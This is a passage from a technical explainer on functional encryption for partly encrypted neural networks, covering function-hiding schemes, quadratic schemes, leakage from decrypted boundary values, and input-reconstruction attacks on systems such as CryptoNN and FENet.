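A layer of m neurons needs m functional keys, one for each row of weights, but only one ciphertext per input. For the second toy neuron, the weights (1, 3) become (4, 7) after multiplication by B. With α = 2, the functional key has the exponents 2, 8 and 14. The evaluator combines it with the same ciphertext as before:

- D₁ has the exponent 2·5 = 10.
- D₂ has the exponent 8·20 + 14·(−5) = 90.
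- The search returns 9.

The key authority needs a fresh α for every neuron. If it used the same α throughout, the evaluator could multiply the keys of two neurons and check whether the result matched the key of a third. A match would show that the third neuron's weights were the sum of the other two neurons' weights.

Each neuron takes n + 1 pairings and one search, so a layer of m neurons takes m(n + 1) pairings and m searches for every input. The m results are the boundary values, which the evaluator passes to the open part.

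### What the security proof assumes

Kim and colleagues prove their scheme secure in the generic group model, an idealised setting in which the attacker sees random labels in place of group elements. To multiply two elements, pair them, or check whether an element is the identity (the element with exponent 0), the attacker must query an oracle. The proof replaces the real scheme with a simulator that receives only the weighted sums, such as 8 and 9, never the weights or inputs. If the attacker cannot distinguish the simulator from the real scheme, it learns nothing from the keys and ciphertexts beyond those sums.

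The simulator must answer the identity checks correctly without knowing B. If B has entries b₁₁, b₁₂, b₂₁ and b₂₂ and the attacker decrypts properly, D₂ has the exponent 8αβ(b₁₁b₂₂ − b₁₂b₂₁), which is 8 times the exponent of D₁ whatever B is. The simulator knows the sum is 8, so it can confirm this relation.

Suppose the attacker instead pairs the first element of K₂ with the second element of C₂. The exponent is αβ(4b₁₁² − 4b₁₁b₂₁ − 3b₂₁²). Each term contains two entries from the first column of B and none from the second. No other pairing of this key with this ciphertext produces such terms, so nothing can cancel them. The determinant in the definition of B* removes all division, so every exponent is a polynomial in the entries of B. For random entries, a non-zero polynomial equals zero with probability at most its degree divided by q, which is negligible, so the simulator can return "not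 the identity" and will almost never be wrong.

The theorem requires the row of weights and the input each to contain at least one non-zero number. Rounding a network's weights can turn a row of very small weights into all zeros. Every element of K₂ would then be the identity, which the evaluator would notice. The weight owner can avoid this by adding a position with 1 in the weights and 0 in the input, which leaves the sum unchanged.

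A proof in the generic group model does not cover attacks that exploit the structure of a particular curve. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks exist for some curves, but say that for a large class of others, none does much better than a generic attack. Advances in cryptanalysis can also make a choice of curve outdated. They have reduced the estimated security of BN-254 to about 100 bits, compared with about 126 for BLS12-381, according to *Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption*.

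The proof also establishes simulation-based security, which is stricter. As with ordinary functional encryption, no scheme can fully achieve this outside an idealised model, so a weight owner using a real group must rely on a weaker guarantee, such as security in the function-hiding game.

### What remains visible

Even if the scheme is perfectly secure, the evaluator learns several things about the layer:

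- **Dimensions.** The evaluator still knows the numbers of inputs and neurons. Dummy inputs and neurons could disguise both, at the cost of extra work.
- **The range of answers.** The evaluator needs the set S to run its search, and S gives a rough idea of how large the weighted sums can be.
- **Boundary values.** The evaluator gets the exact sum for every neuron, before the activation function discards any of it.
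- **Equal outputs.** Two neurons with the same weights and bias give the same answer on every input, although their keys look unrelated. Likewise, repeated inputs have different ciphertexts but identical boundary values. A match on one input alone proves little, because different rows can give the same sum.

### Schemes with standard assumptions

Other function-hiding schemes also use pairings but do not rely on the generic group model. Bishop and colleagues based theirs on the symmetric external Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem is hard in both G₁ and G₂. Early schemes of this kind had longer keys and ciphertexts. Kim and colleagues counted between 2n + 5 and 4n + 8 group elements for a list of n numbers in three schemes from 2016 and 2017, compared with n + 1 in their own.

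Alborch Escobar and colleagues nearly closed this gap in 2024 with a scheme that needs n + 2 elements and assumes only that the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem is hard in G₂. They nest one copy of the scheme of Abdalla and colleagues inside another. For the first toy neuron, let the master secret key be the two lists v = (1, 2) and u = (2, 1, 1).

1. The key authority picks the random number 3 and adds 3·v to the weights (2, 1), which gives (5, 7). It puts the 3 in front to get (3, 5, 7). It also includes −(2·3 + 1·5 + 1·7) = −18, calculated with u.
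2. The input provider puts −(1·3 + 2·2) = −7, calculated with v, in front of the input (3, 2). It picks the random number 4 and adds 4·u, which gives (1, 7, 6). It also sends the 4.
3. The evaluator uses pairings to compute 3·1 + 5·7 + 7·6 − 4·18 = 8 in the exponent.

All these numbers are exponents, so the evaluator does not see them. The result is g_T⁸ with no random factor, so the evaluator can build its baby-step table once and reuse it.

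The security theorem covers any number of functional keys but only one ciphertext, whereas a network needs a new ciphertext for each input. A weight owner could avoid this limit by swapping the roles of the weights and the inputs, as in the ordinary scheme. Every neuron would then need its own master secret key, and every input would need m functional keys instead of one ciphertext.

In the generic-group scheme of Kim and colleagues, the matrix B has n² entries, or 614,656 for a neuron with 784 inputs. A newer generic-group scheme, from *Efficient Function-Hiding Inner Product Functional Encryption* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaces B with a structured matrix that takes only 3n − 1 numbers to store, or 2,351 for the same neuron. Setup time grows in proportion to n instead of n³.

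### Can a scheme do without pairings?

Hajiabadi, Langrehr and Wang proved in *Generic-Group Barriers for Function-Hiding and Multi-Input Functional Encryption* (2026) that function hiding for weighted sums is impossible in the generic group model without pairings. This does not contradict the proof by Kim and colleagues, whose version of the model includes a pairing. If the scheme limits either the number of functional keys or the number of ciphertexts, a one-way function is enough to achieve function hiding.

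Lattice problems such as learning with errors are another possible foundation. They are attractive because a large quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms and so break every pairing-based scheme, while no efficient quantum attack on learning with errors is known. Ünal, in *Impossibility Results for Lattice-Based Functional Encryption Schemes*, showed that the usual design of lattice schemes cannot provide function hiding for weighted sums with an unlimited number of keys. The result applies to schemes with two features:

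- To decrypt, the evaluator applies a low-degree polynomial to the ciphertext and rounds the result.
- To encrypt, the input provider prepares random low-degree polynomials without looking at x, then inserts x into them.

The attacker asks for many functional keys for a row of zeros. Each key must decrypt every ciphertext to 0, so decryption gives only a small error before rounding. A list of these errors can replace the original ciphertext, because it still contains enough information about x for decryption to succeed reasonably often. Ünal then proves that a list of such small numbers, produced by low-degree polynomials, cannot hide x.

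This result rules out only some constructions from learning with errors, although Alborch Escobar and colleagues describe it as showing that such constructions are impossible. Ünal conjectures, but does not prove, that the first feature alone rules out function hiding. A scheme with more complex decryption might avoid the problem. *Lower Bounds for Lattice-based Compact Functional Encryption* extends the result to schemes with short ciphertexts, under similar restrictions.

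A layer with fixed weights needs only m functional keys, so its owner could avoid both impossibility results by accepting a limit on the number of keys. But in the general-purpose schemes that set such a limit, each input to a layer with thousands of neurons would need a ciphertext thousands of times longer than an input to a single neuron would.

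## How does a partly encrypted network with quadratic functions work?

In the function-hiding schemes, a pairing multiplies a hidden weight by a hidden input. Dufour-Sans, Gay and Pointcheval left the weights readable in *Reading in the Dark* (2018) and used the pairing to multiply hidden inputs together. Their scheme can therefore square a neuron's weighted sum without revealing the sum, which is enough to run a small network on an encrypted image. Their prototype recognised handwritten digits with 97.54% accuracy.

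Ryffel and colleagues, a group that included all three, turned this into a network with an encrypted part and an open part, and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019 as *Partially Encrypted Deep Learning using Functional Encryption*. They intended it for uses such as a mail server that sorts encrypted email while the recipient is offline, or a messaging service that filters out abusive content without reading its users' messages. Both uses hide the input rather than the weights, but the group also measured what an evaluator can learn from the boundary values, and this leakage is a problem for any partly encrypted network.

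### The quadratic scheme

The scheme takes two lists of n integers, x and y, and computes functions of the form

q(x, y) = the sum of qᵢⱼ·xᵢ·yⱼ over all i and j

In a neural network, x and y are both the input, so q is a weighted sum of squares and products of inputs. Let p be the number of elements in each group. The four algorithms are:

1. **Setup.** The key authority picks two lists of n random numbers, s and t, as the master secret key. It publishes g₁^(sᵢ) and g₂^(tᵢ) for every i.
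2. **Encryption.** The input provider picks a random number γ and a random 2 × 2 matrix W that has an inverse. For each i, it forms two pairs of exponents: aᵢ = (W⁻¹)ᵀ·(xᵢ, γsᵢ) and bᵢ = W·(yᵢ, −tᵢ). The ciphertext consists of g₁^γ and all the elements g₁^(aᵢ) and g₂^(bᵢ).
3. **Key generation.** The functional key is g₂^(q(s,t)), together with the coefficients of q.
4. **Decryption.** The evaluator pairs g₁^(aᵢ) with g₂^(bⱼ), raises the result to the power qᵢⱼ, and multiplies these results together for all i and j. It then multiplies by e(g₁^γ, g₂^(q(s,t))) and finds the exponent by a bounded discrete logarithm.

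The input provider never learns s or t. It works with the published elements, so aᵢ and bᵢ exist only as exponents.

Decryption works because W cancels, much as B and B* do in the scheme of Kim and colleagues. Each pairing gives the exponent aᵢ·bⱼ = xᵢyⱼ − γsᵢtⱼ, a product of inputs minus a mask. The sum of these exponents, weighted by the coefficients of q, is q(x, y) − γq(s, t), and the functional key supplies the missing γq(s, t). The evaluator cannot remove the mask from a single product because that would require multiplying three hidden numbers, γ, sᵢ and tⱼ, and a pairing multiplies only two.

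Without W, the ciphertext would contain g₁^(xᵢ), and anyone could find a small xᵢ by trying possible values. The input provider makes a fresh W for each ciphertext and shares it with nobody, so anyone with the public key can encrypt.

Ryffel and colleagues proved the scheme secure in the generic group model. Unlike the proof by Abdalla and colleagues, theirs allows the attacker to choose its two messages after seeing the public key and some functional keys. An attacker that performs Q group operations and asks for Q′ keys has an advantage of at most about 12(6n + 3 + Q + Q′)²/p. With 784 inputs and a 256-bit p, even 2⁸⁰ operations give an advantage below 2⁻⁹⁰.

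### The toy layer with squares

The toy layer has the weights (2, 1) and (1, 3) and turns the input (3, 2) into 8 and 9. Suppose the encrypted part now squares both sums and subtracts the second square from the first. The evaluator then receives 8² − 9² = −17 instead of 8 and 9.

The evaluator could write this as a function of the inputs, 3x₁² − 2x₁x₂ − 8x₂², and pair every input with every other. A shorter way is to compute the weighted sums first, while they are still encrypted. The evaluator raises the elements of the ciphertext to the powers 2 and 1 and multiplies the results, which adds the exponents with those weights. This gives a valid encryption of 8 under a master secret key combined in the same way. The table uses s = (1, 3), t = (1, 1), γ = 2 and a matrix W with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

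| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 3 | input provider | a₁ and b₁ | (1, 1) and (5, 2) |
| Encrypt 2 | input provider | a₂ and b₂ | (−4, 10) and (3, 1) |
| First neuron | evaluator | 2a₁ + a₂ and 2b₁ + b₂ | (−2, 12) and (13, 5) |
| Second neuron | evaluator | a₁ + 3a₂ and b₁ + 3b₂ | (−11, 31) and (14, 5) |
| First square | evaluator | −2·13 + 12·5 | 34 |
| Second square | evaluator | −11·14 + 31·5 | 1 |
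| Functional key | key authority | 5·3 − 10·4 | −25 |
| Decryption | evaluator | 34 − 1 + 2·(−25) | −17 |

Subtracting a mask of 30 turns 64 into 34, and subtracting a mask of 80 turns 81 into 1, so the squares themselves never appear. The key removes only the difference between the masks.

An evaluator who knows the weights can work out the input from (8, 9). With a single number, the evaluator is usually less certain. For instance, the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 2) both give 0. But an evaluator who gets −17 and knows that the inputs are non-negative whole numbers can still work out (3, 2), because 17 is prime, so 8 and 9 are the only non-negative whole numbers whose squares differ by 17. Decrypting fewer numbers reduces what the evaluator can learn, but by how much depends on which inputs are possible.

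### From the scheme to a network

The images in the experiments of Ryffel and colleagues had 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 inputs, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The network processes an image as follows:

1. The evaluator combines the encrypted pixels into 40 encrypted weighted sums, one for each neuron. A constant 1 added to the input takes care of the biases.
2. It squares each sum with pairings.
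3. For each output, it multiplies the squares by that output's weights and adds them up, still in the exponent.
4. It removes the mask with the functional key for that output and searches for the exponent. These results are the boundary values.
5. It runs the open layers on the boundary values and reads off the digit.

Dufour-Sans and colleagues had stopped after the fourth step. Their network had ten outputs, one for each digit, and its answer was the digit with the largest output. Ryffel and colleagues found that adding open layers improved accuracy.

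Forming the 40 sums first saves most of the computation. Each aᵢ and bⱼ has two entries, so each product of hidden numbers takes two pairings. A function that may contain any product of two of the n pixels needs about 2n² pairings, while a function of d weighted sums needs about 2d². If the function contains only the squares of those sums, which makes its coefficient matrix diagonal, it needs 2d.

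| What the function may contain | Pairings | With 784 pixels and 40 sums |
|---|---|---|
| any product of two pixels | 2n² | 1,229,312 |
| any product of two sums | 2d² | 3,200 |
| squares of sums only | 2d | 80 |

All outputs can reuse the same 80 pairings, and each functional key adds one more. Forming the sums takes many exponentiations (Ryffel and colleagues count about 2dn), but pairings are the bottleneck.

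In a network with one output, keeping only the squares would not reduce accuracy, because any quadratic function of 40 sums is also a weighted sum of the squares of 40 other sums. With several outputs, accuracy drops because they must all share the same 40 sums. Ryffel and colleagues judged the small drop worth the saving.

They also compressed the weights and the pixels to 4-bit numbers, which keeps the outputs small enough for a quick search. Every decryption uses the same search table, as in the scheme of Abdalla and colleagues. Classifying an image took about three seconds. Training does not use the encryption, which Panzade and Takabi found true of every quadratic design they reviewed.

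### Why the weights stay readable

The evaluator needs the weights as exponents, as in the scheme of Abdalla and colleagues. Here it uses them both to form the 40 sums and to combine their squares. Ryffel and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme does not hide the function. They left this to future work and said it would be useful for sensitive networks.

Hiding the weights too is harder for a quadratic function than for a plain weighted sum. If the weights were encrypted, the square of a weighted sum would contain terms such as w₁·x₁·w₁·x₁, a product of four hidden numbers. The design can compute the square only because the weights are known, and raising an element to a known power needs no pairing.

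One way to avoid this is for the input provider to multiply the inputs before encrypting them. For the toy input (3, 2), it would compute x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², which are 9, 6 and 4, and encrypt that list with a function-hiding scheme for weighted sums. A functional key for (3, −2, −8) then gives 27 − 12 − 32 = −17, and the evaluator sees neither the weights nor the two sums. But an image with 784 pixels has 307,720 such products, and each needs a pairing for every output, compared with 80 pairings in total when the weights are readable. The input provider would also have to hold the secret encryption key.

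### What the decrypted outputs gave away

The outputs of the encrypted part contain far more information than the identity of the digit, which takes less than four bits to specify. *Speed Reading in the Dark* (Bahadori, Järvinen and colleagues, 2021), which describes a hardware accelerator built for the scheme, gives the example of an image of an 8 that scored 369,138,349 for the digit 8 and −376,309,258 for the digit 9. An evaluator sees ten such scores for every image, and the security proof does not limit what the evaluator may infer from them.

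To test how much the scores reveal, Ryffel and colleagues made 60,000 distorted images of digits in two fonts. The network's task was to name the digit, and the font stood for something private, such as the interests of a person whose email a server is checking for spam. The adversary was an evaluator who read the boundary values and trained a second network to guess the font from them. The evaluator can easily get training examples, since anyone with the public key can encrypt their own images and run them through the system.

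The adversary's network expanded the ten outputs back to 784 numbers and passed them to a convolutional network, a standard kind of image classifier. After fewer than ten passes through the training data, it classified the font correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Ryffel and colleagues also used a stricter test, modelled on the security game for encryption, in which the adversary had to distinguish two images of the same digit in different fonts. Because the digit was fixed, the images varied less, and the adversary's accuracy rose to 96.9%. Nobody had trained the encrypted part of the network to pass on the font, but its outputs contained enough information to identify it, a problem they call collateral learning.

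Two fonts in artificial images are easy to tell apart, but Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen*, found similar leaks with personal data. They trained networks to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and trained other networks to infer the person's sex from the boundary values. The income prediction alone reveals something about sex, because the two are correlated in the data, but the boundary values always revealed more. With six to ten of them, an attacker could tell with very high confidence that a person was male. The results for some small ethnic groups are less reliable, since one of them made up under 1% of the records.

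Carpov and colleagues did not need to encrypt anything for these experiments, because the evaluator sees the same decrypted numbers with any scheme. In their example, a health authority issues functional keys to a drug company that wants to run a network on patients' data. They conclude that the authority must keep the master key safe and also judge, before issuing each functional key, how much the key's outputs would reveal about a patient, alone and together with the outputs of earlier keys.

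### Fewer outputs and a simulated adversary

A network that picks the largest score needs one output for each digit, but with open layers the designer can decrypt fewer. Ryffel and colleagues found that three outputs were enough for 97.1% accuracy on the digits, about two points below the best result. The adversary's accuracy on the font started to fall significantly with fewer than seven outputs, and averaged 76.4% with four. Carpov and colleagues found that five outputs followed by a small open network classified handwritten digits as well as ten scores with no open network.

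An accuracy of 76.4% is still a serious leak, so Ryffel and colleagues also changed how they trained the encrypted part. They attached two branches to it. One was the open part, which names the digit, and the other was a simulated adversary, which names the font. Training then looks for the weights that achieve

min over θ_q of [ min over θ_pub of L_pub(θ_q, θ_pub) − α · min over θ_priv of L_priv(θ_q, θ_priv) ]

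Here θ_q, θ_pub and θ_priv are the weights of the encrypted part, the open part and the simulated adversary. L_pub and L_priv measure the errors of the two branches, each of which learns to do its own task as well as it can from the boundary values. Because of the minus sign, the encrypted part learns to make the adversary's errors large, even when the adversary is at its best. The number α sets how much weight this goal gets relative to identifying the digit. Ryffel and colleagues chose 1.7 after finding that accuracy on the digits barely changed over a wide range of values.

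After 50 passes of this training, they trained the adversary for another 50 passes to identify the fonts, with the digit fixed. Three to five outputs gave the best compromise. With compressed weights, the network classified 97.72% of the digits correctly, while an adversary identified the font correctly 55.27% of the time.

A real adversary may not resemble the simulated one, so Ryffel and colleagues tried ten other kinds of classifier on the boundary values. Scores ranged from 52.5% for logistic regression to 58.9% for random forests and gradient boosting. Neural networks smaller than the simulated adversary performed poorly, and larger ones could do somewhat better, up to a point. Ryffel and colleagues suggest that methods such as nearest neighbours, which scored 58.1%, did relatively well because they work so differently from the adversary used in training.

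These figures are a large improvement on 96.9%, but they are accuracies for a single image. If someone always writes in the same font and the adversary's errors on different images are independent, a majority vote over 101 images, each guessed with 58.9% accuracy, would be right more than 95% of the time. Errors in practice are probably not independent, which would weaken the attack, but an evaluator that serves the same people for months has many more than 101 inputs.

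The more basic limit is that the designer has to name the sensitive feature in advance and have training data labelled with it. Training against an adversary that looks for fonts doesn't ensure that any other feature of the image is hidden. Ryffel and colleagues left open how to protect every feature except the one the network is meant to reveal. Carpov and colleagues argued that their attack, which reconstructs whole inputs, would still work "quite efficiently" against this design.

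A weight owner could not use the remedy directly either, because the simulated adversary learns to predict a label that varies from image to image, while the weights are the same for every input. Reducing the number of outputs is easier to adapt to hiding weights, because it also gives the evaluator fewer equations about them.

### Later uses of the design

*Privacy-Preserving Spam Filtering using Functional Encryption* (Wang, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2020) implements the spam filter that Ryffel and colleagues had proposed. The sender's email program counts how often each of 2,000 to 5,000 chosen words occurs in a message and encrypts the counts. The recipient's mail server forms 40 weighted sums, squares them and decrypts 20 outputs. Two open layers then use these outputs to decide whether the message is spam. The filter was more than 96% accurate on three public collections of email.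 The recipient gives the server both the functional key and the model, so here too the server can read the weights.

A spam filter only needs to answer yes or no, and 20 outputs reveal much more than that. Wang and colleagues trained a network to detect from those outputs whether an email contained particular words, choosing the ten that best distinguish spam from other email. The network was right more than 90% of the time. This figure is harder to interpret than the one for fonts, because if a word occurs in one email in ten, always answering "absent" is also right 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues still concluded that the server could learn about the content of emails, and they left training against a simulated adversary for future work.

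Bahadori and colleagues used their accelerator to run a larger network than software could comfortably handle. It had 128 hidden neurons and classified pictures of clothing with more than 87.5% accuracy in under half a second. The best ordinary networks reach about 95% on the same pictures. Their work did not cover function-hiding schemes.

They also point out that an outsider may learn something by timing the evaluator. The search for the exponent takes longer when the output is large, and the time needed to raise an element to a power depends on the power, which here is a weight. The evaluator can prevent both leaks by always performing the maximum number of steps, but this slows decryption. It would protect readable weights from outsiders, though not from the evaluator itself.

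None of these systems removes the boundary values. In *Fully Encrypted Machine Learning Protocol using Functional Encryption*, Hong, Kim and colleagues cite the leaks that Carpov and colleagues found as their reason for a different design. Each quadratic layer in this design produces a new ciphertext, and the evaluator decrypts only the final result.

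## What happens when only the first linear layer is encrypted?

Ryffel and colleagues squared the weighted sums before the evaluator decrypted anything. In a simpler design, the evaluator decrypts the sums themselves and computes every activation function. This needs only the inner-product scheme of Abdalla and colleagues, which uses no pairings. In *Privacy Preserving Data Classification using Inner-product Functional Encryption*, Ligier, Carpov and colleagues used this scheme to classify handwritten digits. Their server decrypts a few weighted sums for each image and passes them to a second, unencrypted classifier. The classifier is meant to stay secret from the users, but the server has to know the weights to decrypt.

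An evaluator that knows both the first layer's weights and the sums it outputs can often calculate the input. One remedy is to hide the weights from the evaluator, which is how research on protecting data led to hiding part of a network from the server that runs it.

### CryptoNN

*CryptoNN* (Xu, Joshi and Li, 2019) extended the design from running a network to training one. In its example, several clinics want to train a network on medical scans but lack the computers and expertise, and privacy rules restrict what they can show a cloud company. The clinics are the input providers, a trusted third party is the key authority, and the cloud server is the evaluator. Because the server trains the network, it also knows all the weights.

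The clinics encrypt their images and labels once, with a public key. The server then repeats five steps for each batch of images:

1. It sends the current first-layer weights to the authority and receives a functional key for each neuron.
2. It decrypts the weighted sums for every image in the batch.
3. It runs the remaining layers on ordinary numbers and arrives at a prediction.
4. It obtains further keys and decrypts the difference between the prediction and the encrypted label.
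5. It works backwards from this difference to correct the weights, a process known as backpropagation.

The authority has to stay online throughout training, because the weights change after every batch and new weights need new keys. With 60,000 images in batches of 64, one pass through the data takes 938 rounds of key requests.

The fourth step uses a small scheme that Xu and colleagues built for single additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. To encrypt a label y, the clinic picks a random r and sends g^r and h^r · g^y, where h = g^s and s is the authority's secret. To let the server subtract a number a, the authority issues the key (g^r)^s · g^a. Dividing the second part of the ciphertext by this key leaves g^(y−a). The server knows a, so it can add a back and read the label. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and have the clinics replace the labels with random codes before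 encrypting them, but the server still finds out which images share a code.

The fifth step has a similar problem. The correction to a first-layer weight is the neuron's error multiplied by the input, which the server is not supposed to know. Xu and colleagues give the formula only for the output layer and describe the rest as normal backpropagation. If the server decrypts the correction instead of calculating it, the correction can reveal the input. In the toy layer, an error of 0.5 in the first neuron and an input of (3, 2) give a correction of (1.5, 1), which the server can divide by 0.5 to recover the input. Adding together the corrections for a batch of images may not prevent this, because a layer of 300 neurons would give the server 300 equations for the 64 unknown values of each pixel.

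Xu and colleagues tested CryptoNN with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST handwritten digits. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes a small window of the image as input, and the same few weights apply to every window, so the input provider encrypts each window as a separate list. They kept about two decimal places of each weight. After two passes through the data, the network was 95.49% accurate, compared with 95.48% without encryption, but training on a personal computer took 57 hours instead of 4. The same team later adapted the approach to data from several sources (Xu, Joshi and Li, 2020, *NN-EMD*).

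They chose functional encryption because under homomorphic encryption the server could not read the results it needs for backpropagation. Training under homomorphic encryption has since proved possible, though slow. One such system, Glyph, took eight days to reach 98.6% accuracy on the same digits.

Xu and colleagues conceded that the decrypted outputs of the first layer might reveal partial information, but maintained that a weighted sum "cannot be used to directly infer the factor", meaning the input. They also assumed that the server would not collect readable images similar to the encrypted ones, which some known attacks required.

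### FENet and function hiding

Panzade and Takabi presented a second training system, FENet, in 2023. *Functional Encryption in Secure Neural Network Training* (Ioniță and Ioniță, 2025) describes it as having the same three parties and almost the same workflow as the first, but using different keys for each image. One version uses the ordinary scheme of Abdalla and colleagues, and the other uses the function-hiding scheme of Kim and colleagues. The ordinary version trained in 2 hours and reached 94.87% accuracy on the handwritten digits, while the function-hiding version took 26 hours and reached 94.5%.

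The extra 24 hours did not hide the weights from the server. In FENet, the server calculates the weights during training and needs keys for them, so it has each row before it receives the key for that row. *Poster*, an earlier paper on the same approach, uses the readable weights as an input to decryption in both versions, although the scheme of Kim and colleagues does not need them. Function hiding would be useful here only if someone other than the server held the weights and made the keys.

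*Poster* also reports a 28-fold speedup over CryptoNN for the ordinary version. Better cryptography may not account for all of it, because the two systems used different software, and CryptoNN's time is for a convolutional network, while the network in *Poster* takes the image as one flat list.

### Solving for the input

Ioniță and Ioniță showed that the server in either system can calculate the images. Their attack uses only the weights and the boundary values, both of which the server has when it follows the protocol. In the toy layer, the server solves the equations 2x₁ + x₂ = 8 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 9 and gets the input, (3, 2).

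The same method, Gaussian elimination, works for any layer with at least as many independent weighted sums as inputs. It needs only one image and no training data. The encryption scheme and the rounding of the weights make no difference, because the server knows the rounded values. Ioniță and Ioniță point out that the attack also works whenever a user sends an encrypted input to a trained network.

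Convolutional layers are especially exposed because they usually produce more numbers than they take in. The first layer of LeNet-5 produces six grids of 28 by 28, or 4,704 weighted sums, several times the number of pixels in the image. Ioniță and Ioniță recovered the images completely. Xu and colleagues had trained LeNet-5 in their main experiment, so the server could have read their training data.

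The second convolutional test used ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The first layer has 16 channels, each giving 1,024 sums, so three channels are enough to solve for the whole picture. The mean squared error of the reconstruction was about 10⁻²⁹, which is only rounding error. An earlier attack that reconstructs images from the corrections shared during training had an error of about 10⁻³ on the same photographs.

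### Layers with fewer neurons than inputs

When there are fewer sums than inputs, the equations have many solutions, but the server usually knows something else about the input. Suppose the toy layer has only its first neuron, and the server knows that both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 3. Then 2x₁ + x₂ = 8 has only one solution, (3, 2). Ligier and colleagues had already given a larger example, with 16 inputs that are each 0 or 1 and only four weighted sums. They tried all 65,536 possibilities in a few seconds.

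This is impossible for a photograph, which has far too many combinations. Ioniță and Ioniță first tried Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, but could not restrict its answers to valid pixel values. They then used linear programming, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming normally also maximises or minimises some quantity, but they had nothing to optimise, so they set that quantity to zero and accepted any solution.

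They tested the method on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels. With 500 neurons, the main object in the picture was recognisable but blurred and noisy. The result became accurate only when the number of neurons approached 1,024. To do better with fewer neurons, they used the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Requiring a pixel to equal the average of its four neighbours did not improve the picture. Requiring it to lie within a chosen distance t of that average did:

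|p − (average of the four neighbours)| ≤ t

With 500 neurons, these inequalities cut the mean squared error from 0.0265 to 0.0063. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the typical pixel error fell from about 16% of the range to about 8%. With 350 neurons, the mean squared error fell from 0.0347 to 0.0157. Adding too many inequalities sometimes made the result worse, presumably because real pictures contain edges. Each image took 80 to 400 milliseconds on an average computer.

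The inequalities suit images, sound and sensor readings, whose neighbouring values are similar, but do not apply to text or to categories such as occupation. A narrow first layer therefore protects some kinds of data better than others, at least when the server has only one set of sums for each input.

During training, the server gets more than one set of keys. CryptoNN's input providers encrypt each image once, but the weights keep changing, and every new functional key works on every old ciphertext. If the toy layer's only neuron changes its weights from (2, 1) to (3, 1), its sum for the same input goes from 8 to 11, and the difference is x₁. With the 938 rounds of keys from one pass through the training data, the server would have more equations from even a single neuron than an MNIST image has pixels, and it could solve for the pixels if enough of the rows are independent after rounding.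 With that many keys, the server could also calculate the master secret key, as the customer could in the swapped version of the scheme.

Ioniță and Ioniță described this attack but did not carry it out, because they thought the countermeasures were obvious. FENet's separate keys prevent the server from using a key made for one image on another. The input provider could also shuffle and re-encrypt the images between passes. But the server would still get new equations about each image in every pass, and could combine them if it worked out which ciphertexts came from the same image.

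### Attacks that learn from examples

Earlier attacks needed far fewer boundary values but more preparation. Ligier, Carpov and colleagues tried two methods in *Information Leakage Analysis of Inner-Product Functional Encryption Based Data Classification* (2017). One trains neural networks to reconstruct the input, and the other uses principal component analysis, which condenses many correlated variables into a few uncorrelated ones. Ioniță and Ioniță note that both work class by class, so the first requires a separate neural network for each digit.

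Carpov and colleagues, who showed with census records that boundary values reveal a person's sex, also tried to reconstruct whole images of digits. Their attacker knows the weights and has a collection of images similar to the encrypted ones. It can therefore calculate the boundary values for each image in the collection and train a network to recover the 784 pixels from those values.

With a single boundary value, this attacker learned about as much as it would from knowing which digit was written. With ten, its reconstructions showed the strokes and style of the original handwriting. Some digits, such as 1, were easier to reconstruct than others, such as 8. Decrypting squared sums instead of plain ones made no significant difference, although plain sums leaked slightly more when there were many of them.

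| | Solving equations | Learning from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the weights | yes | yes, to prepare the examples |
| Needs similar images | no | yes |
| Boundary values | hundreds or more for a photograph | up to ten for a handwritten digit |
| Result | exact if there are enough equations | an estimate |

Xu and colleagues had ruled out the second kind of attack by assuming that the server collects no similar images, but the first kind doesn't need any. Both kinds use the weights, though an attacker could carry out the second without them if it had a supply of inputs whose boundary values it had seen.

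### Keeping the first layer with the client

The server needs the boundary values to run the rest of the network, so Ioniță and Ioniță hide the weights instead. In both of their fixes, the client owns the data and the first layer, and the server owns the later layers.

The first repair uses function hiding. For each image or batch:

1. The client encrypts the input and makes a functional key for each row of its first-layer weights.
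2. It sends the ciphertext and the keys to the server.
3. The server decrypts the weighted sums and runs the rest of the network.
4. The server works backwards through its own layers and sends the client the error of each first-layer neuron.
5. The client multiplies these errors by the input, corrects its weights and makes new functional keys.

In the toy layer, the server receives 8 and 9 but never (2, 1), (1, 3) or (3, 2). Suppose it returns the errors 1 and −1, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, is 0.1. The client subtracts 0.1 · 1 · (3, 2) from the first row and 0.1 · (−1) · (3, 2) from the second. The new rows are (1.7, 0.8) and (1.3, 3.2), which the client converts to integers for the next keys.

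Of the networks that researchers have designed with functional encryption, this is the clearest example of hiding weights from the server that runs the network. The client owns the weights, issues the keys and provides the inputs, while the server only evaluates the network. Whoever encrypts the inputs must hold a secret key that could expose the weights, but this is not a problem here because the client already has them. The design does not suit a model company whose customer supplies the inputs, because the customer would also have the weights.

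Ioniță and Ioniță did not implement this repair, because function hiding relies on slow pairings and the client has to take part in every update anyway. They still consider it important in theory. If a future scheme let the server update a functional key during training without learning the weights, the client would no longer need to send new keys.

The second repair removes the encryption. The client computes the weighted sums itself and sends 8 and 9 to the server as ordinary numbers. The server continues as before and returns the errors, which the client uses to correct its weights. Ioniță and Ioniță recognise that this is very similar to split learning, an existing method in which a client and a server each train part of one network.

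In both repairs, the server sees the same boundary values and the client knows the weights and the input. Encryption therefore adds no secrecy during training, and it takes the client more computation than computing the layer directly. For 784 pixels and 300 neurons, the weighted sums take 235,200 ordinary multiplications. In the scheme of Kim and colleagues, multiplying the input by the secret matrix B* alone takes 614,656 multiplications of very large numbers. The client would also have to make 300 new functional keys, each with 785 group elements, after every correction.

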